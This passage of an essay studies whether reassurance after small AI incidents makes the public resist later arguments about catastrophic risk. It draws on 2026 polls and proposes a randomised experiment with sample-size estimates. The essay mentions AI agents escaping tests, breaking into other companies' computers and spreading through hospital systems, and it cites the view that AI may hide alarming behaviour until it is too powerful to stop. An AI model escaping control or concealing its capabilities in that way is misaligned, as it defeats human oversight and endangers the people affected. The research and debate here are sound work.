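Resistance to arguments about catastrophic risk need not make people indifferent to an actual disaster. If AI agents spread through hospital computers in several countries and surgeons had to cancel operations, nobody would need an argument to believe that harm was happening. A person who had dismissed every argument about catastrophic risk could be as frightened as anyone else.

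There is some evidence that a message can soften people's reaction to a later event. Weiler, Matt and Hess (2021), in *Immunizing with information*, studied 558 people using a customer-service chatbot that failed to give a meaningful reply. Such a failure normally makes people more likely to give up on the chatbot, but this effect was smaller when a message had told them beforehand that it performed poorly.

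People who already expect failures learn little from another one. If the public comes to expect AI agents to break out of tests occasionally, it may at first treat a much larger escape as just another escape. But a useless chatbot reply wastes only a few minutes of a customer's time, so the simulated airliner explosion in the study of Department of Homeland Security messages is a better comparison. People in that study stayed more confident in the authorities but did not become less afraid of flying. That combination could be dangerous if the authorities did not have the situation under control.

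The most likely harm from earlier reassurance is delay. In the first hours of the hospital outbreak, nobody would know how far it had spread or what the agents were doing. Many people would rely on what they remembered from earlier incidents, in which agents got out of a test and a company soon stopped them. Residents who came through the first shock of the Loma Prieta earthquake seem to have reasoned this way about the aftershocks.

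A short delay can matter if the harm grows quickly. If the number of affected computers doubled every day, a three-day delay would mean eight times as many to deal with. Engineers and officials would have to respond first, and they would have better information than the public. But some of them would have heard the same reassurances, and they might need public support for drastic measures, such as switching off services that millions of people use.

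As the damage mounted, people would find it harder to keep believing the earlier explanation. But this would help only if the disaster developed slowly enough for people to see it and still act. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems may do nothing clearly alarming until they are too powerful to stop. If so, the public would have only arguments to go on while there was still time to act, and even modest resistance to those arguments could do great harm.

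## What the 2026 polls show and what experiment would test the claim

Reassurance after small incidents can protect people's belief that AI will stay under human control only if they still hold that belief. The fourth premise is that enough people do, but by autumn 2026 pollsters were finding so much worry about AI that this was no longer obvious.

### The September polls

Four polls of American adults came out in the second half of September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes one that Public First ran for the news site Politico. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers another, by Reuters and Ipsos. The other two are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

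| Pollster | Dates and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
| CBS News | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one |
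| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" |

In Public First's poll, 63 per cent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and in Quinnipiac's, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. If all these people have stopped believing that humans will stay in control, most respondents no longer hold the belief that reassurance is meant to protect.

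But many of them may still believe it. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). That is close to the 37 per cent who chose Public First's two strongest answers, so the two polls may have found much the same opinions. The larger headline figures also count people who see a moderate risk or feel somewhat concerned. Some people may even say they are concerned about extinction because it would be so terrible, although they think it very unlikely.

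The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked people whether they worried more about humans or autonomous AI agents using AI to harm humanity. Fifty-two per cent said humans, and 33 per cent said AI agents. People who fear what criminals will do with AI may well assume that it will obey them. If so, they still hold the protected belief, and an argument that nobody can control AI might be new to them.

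None of these figures measures whether people expect AI to stay under human control. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, came closer. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people could give that answer whether or not they expect it to happen.

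### Whether alarm has fallen

If the incidents had made people harder to alarm, worry might have fallen over the summer. Checking whether it did requires answers to the same question at different times, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare.

Comparing different questions can easily mislead. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March poll were concerned about AI. That figure was for AI in general, while September's 73 per cent was for human survival, so the seven-point gap does not show that concern fell. In Ipsos's September poll, 39 per cent thought AI's effect on society was negative, and in its October poll 57 per cent said AI was bad for society. This difference probably comes mostly from the answers people gave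 or could give, since half of the September respondents were unsure or did not answer, while nearly everyone in October chose "good" or "bad".

Pollsters have repeated a few questions in the same form. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who called AI's effect negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points, so opinion may not have changed. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

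The longest series comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. That November, YouGov found 43 per cent of 1,989 adults concerned. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36 per cent of 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports.

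This is the only clear fall in alarm in these comparisons, and it happened well before the 2026 incidents. In April 2023 ChatGPT was only a few months old. By late 2024 many people had used a chatbot and come to no harm, so familiarity may have calmed them without anyone answering their worries.

Concern had risen again by September 2026, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives, 44 per cent were concerned, compared with 45 per cent in 2023. The figures don't show that a summer of incidents made either group calmer. But they are three years apart, so liberals' concern may have risen before July 2026, and conservatives' may have fallen and recovered.

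Another survey would make a better baseline. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to choose words that described their feelings about advances in AI. Of these, 47 per cent chose "concerned", 23 per cent "scared" and 11 per cent "indifferent". If YouGov repeated the question, more "indifferent" answers would suggest habituation, and more "scared" answers would fit a warning-shot effect. Respondents were also asked about AI's effects on society, and 46 per cent expected them to be negative.

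Worry was still common in October, when 64 per cent of adults in the Associated Press poll thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune. Without earlier answers to the same question, we cannot tell whether people were more or less worried than in September.

Interview dates also matter. Two fears about AI were in the top ten of Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, the first to ask about AI specifically. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9 per cent feared AI would harm the political process. Chapman did its interviews in April, before the summer's incidents became public, so those incidents can't explain the results.

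### Groups that are less worried

YouGov's figures suggest that conservatives are the group in which to look for the protected belief. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 29 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious. Republicans were also less worried in the October ABC poll, where 24 per cent of them and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction. A Republican who read about the Hugging Face attack, decided that it was only a security failure, and then dismissed the September warnings would fit the claim well.

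However, she may have had another reason to dismiss them. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and people often follow their party's leader on questions they know little about. The difference between the parties also seems fairly new. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in a survey taken before the incidents. Pew asked a different question from YouGov, but YouGov's 2023 figures show a similar balance.

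The difference was smaller in some polls. Public First found that 60 per cent of Donald Trump's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's. CBS News found that opinions did not closely follow party or age. Republicans are therefore more likely to hold the protected belief, but many of them are worried too.

Occupation is less helpful. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that "a technology" would end humanity and 51 per cent were not, compared with 41 and 45 per cent of all adults. Those who had worked in the industry were more likely to have an opinion, but not clearly calmer. The question also did not mention AI.

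People who use AI often are not reliably calmer either. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. But in Chapman's survey, 46 per cent of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. The surveys were three years apart and asked about different dangers.

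Some frequent users may still hold the belief without being able to say why, like the students in McGuire's experiments who had never had to defend brushing their teeth. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that using AI "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The survey does not prove that using AI causes the confidence, because confident people may be more inclined to use it.

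People who see almost no danger hold the clearest reassured belief. Public First asked its questions in America, Canada and four European countries. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 22 and 33 per cent of people in each country thought the risk of AI destroying humanity was very low or absent. In Quinnipiac's American poll, 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The fourth premise is therefore probably true of a large minority, but it looks doubtful for the public as a whole.

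Reassurance would also have to come from someone this minority believes. Quinnipiac found that 24 per cent of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 per cent had little or none. In Pfau and Wan's research, messages issued before a crisis helped only among people who already liked the company. If that applies here, a company's own reassurance might work on about a quarter of the public at most.

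People seem more willing to believe the same leaders when they give warnings. About half of Public First's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26 per cent thought it was marketing. That 26 per cent are the most likely to dismiss the next warning, but the poll cannot show whether the incidents made them sceptical or they always had been.

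### Inoculating people who are already worried

Doctors give most vaccines to healthy people, but they use some to treat people who are already ill. Therapeutic inoculation extends McGuire's vaccine analogy to people who already hold the view the inoculator wants to argue against. If it worked for AI, the fourth premise would matter less, because reassurance could affect the worried majority too.

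If people already think AI will probably escape human control, an explanation of the Hugging Face attack has to do more than ordinary inoculation. It first has to persuade them that human control is more likely than they thought, and then help them resist later arguments for their old view. If it does only the first, it is ordinary persuasion, and the next good argument may change their minds back.

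Some of the earlier evidence suggests this is possible. Critics of the electronics chain held on to their attitudes better after reading a refutation, and conversations with an AI model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But those people weren't seeing new evidence for their views every few weeks. Each new AI incident may confirm what a worried person already thought, and reassurance has to overcome that too.

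Therapeutic inoculation should be easier to see in polls than ordinary inoculation, because it starts by making worried people less worried. None of the repeated poll questions shows this happening in 2026. That is some evidence against a strong therapeutic effect, although other news could have hidden a weaker one.

### Why the polls cannot settle the question

There was also a lot of other AI news. In early September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies soon called for slower development. The Straits Times reports that 69 per cent of people in the Reuters and Ipsos poll had followed news of those calls. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presents its September poll as a response to that week's warnings rather than to the incidents.

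By the time of these polls, most people had encountered both the small incidents and prominent warnings of something worse. Suppose that, without the incidents, the warnings would have raised the share of people calling AI harmful by eight points, but inoculation reduced that rise by five points. Pollsters would find a three-point rise. They would find the same rise if the warnings were weak and nobody was inoculated, or if the warnings did nothing and the incidents caused the whole rise. Pollsters cannot distinguish these cases because they cannot observe the same public without the incidents.

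Most polls also question different people each time. If a tenth of the public became alarmed over the summer and another tenth became calmer, the totals would not change, but interviewing the same people again would reveal both shifts. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that questioned 1,241 people in February or March and again between 16 June and 19 July. The second round ended just as news of the attack broke, so it would make a good baseline. Another round with the same people could show who became calmer after the incidents, but not whether reassurance was the reason.

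The most basic difficulty is that people's current beliefs are a poor guide to how far an argument will move them, as McGuire's supportive essays showed. Two people might both say they are somewhat concerned about AI, but one could become very concerned after reading a good essay, while the other has an answer to every point in it.

Levels of concern don't show how much people care about acting, either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the incidents. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A habituated public might answer this way, but so might one that feels helpless or is more worried about immediate problems such as paying rent.

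### An experiment that could test the claim

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by deciding at random what each person sees. They would begin by asking people how likely it is that humans will keep control of AI, among questions on other subjects so that the purpose is not obvious. About a week later, each person would read one of the following:

- an article on an unrelated subject
- a news report of a small incident, in which AI agents leave a test, enter another company's computers, and do little damage before staff stop them
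- a reassuring statement that people have AI under control, with no mention of an incident
- the news report followed by an explanation of why the incident is no cause for wider alarm

Half of each group would then read a full-length argument for catastrophic risk that does not mention the incident, while the other half would read an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 100, how likely AI is to escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Some people would read the argument immediately, and others three weeks later.

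The table gives invented averages to show what each explanation predicts. In each cell, the left number is for people who did not read the argument and the right number is for people who did.

| Seen first | Inoculation | Habituation | Warning shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 40, 50 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 |
| Incident alone | 43, 53 | 40, 45 | 48, 60 |
| Reassurance alone | 36, 46 | 36, 46 | 36, 46 |
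| Incident and reassurance | 39, 44 | 36, 41 | 44, 56 |

If inoculation occurs, the argument raises people's estimates by ten points in every group except the one that saw both the incident and the reassurance, where it raises them by only five. Reassurance alone makes people calmer but doesn't weaken their response to the argument. If habituation occurs, the argument has less effect on everyone who read about the incident, with or without reassurance. If the incident acts as a warning shot, it raises people's estimates and makes the argument more persuasive.

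Researchers would have to compare people's final level of worry as well as how much the argument changed it. Suppose the incident alone raised the average to 58 and the argument then raised it to 60, while people who read only the argument ended at 50. Those who saw the incident first would be more worried, even though the argument's two-point effect might look like resistance. The incident would have acted as a warning shot, raising worry so much that the argument added little.

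Habituation requires repetition, so an extra group should read about several incidents over a few weeks with no reassurance. If people became calmer after one harmless incident but responded normally to the argument, they would probably have learned from a near miss.

The experiment would need many participants. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For a comparison of two groups, the number needed in each is:

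n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the expected difference, measured in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 393 people.

That would be enough to learn whether the incident changes people's worry. Testing for inoculation needs a larger sample, because researchers have to measure whether the argument has a smaller effect in one group than in another. This is called an interaction. It compares two differences, each with its own sampling error, so detecting it takes twice as many people in each cell, or about 785 for an interaction of 0.2. With eight combinations of first message and later argument, that makes 6,280 people, or 12,560 if researchers test both the immediate and the delayed argument. If a third of the people in the delayed version dropped out, researchers would have to start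 with almost 1,180 in each of its cells.

An interaction of 0.2 standard deviations would be fairly large. In one of McGuire's experiments, refuting objections other than those in the later attack removed about 30 per cent of the attack's effect. At that rate, the argument for catastrophic risk would have to move uninoculated people by about 0.67 standard deviations to produce an interaction of 0.2. A few headlines are unlikely to move people that much, so researchers should use a long essay or a conversation. If the interaction were only 0.1, they would need about 3,140 people per cell.

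Researchers would also need enough people who expect humans to stay in control. If only a quarter of volunteers qualified, they would have to screen about 25,000 people to fill the eight groups in the immediate version. They could also assign some of the worried volunteers to the same groups and analyse them separately to test therapeutic inoculation.

The delayed groups should not rate AI's dangers on the day they read the first message, because an immediate test can make an inoculation last longer than it would in ordinary life. People in every group will also have heard about real incidents already, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers could reduce this problem by using a real but little-known case and by asking at the end what people already knew. Even then, finding no difference between the groups might mean only that everyone had already heard about such incidents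 in the news.

Another version of the experiment would test whether any resistance applies only to warnings. After the same first messages, some people would read a strong argument that AI is safe instead of one that it is dangerous. If those who had seen the incident and the reassurance also resisted this argument, they would have become warier of claims about AI in general.
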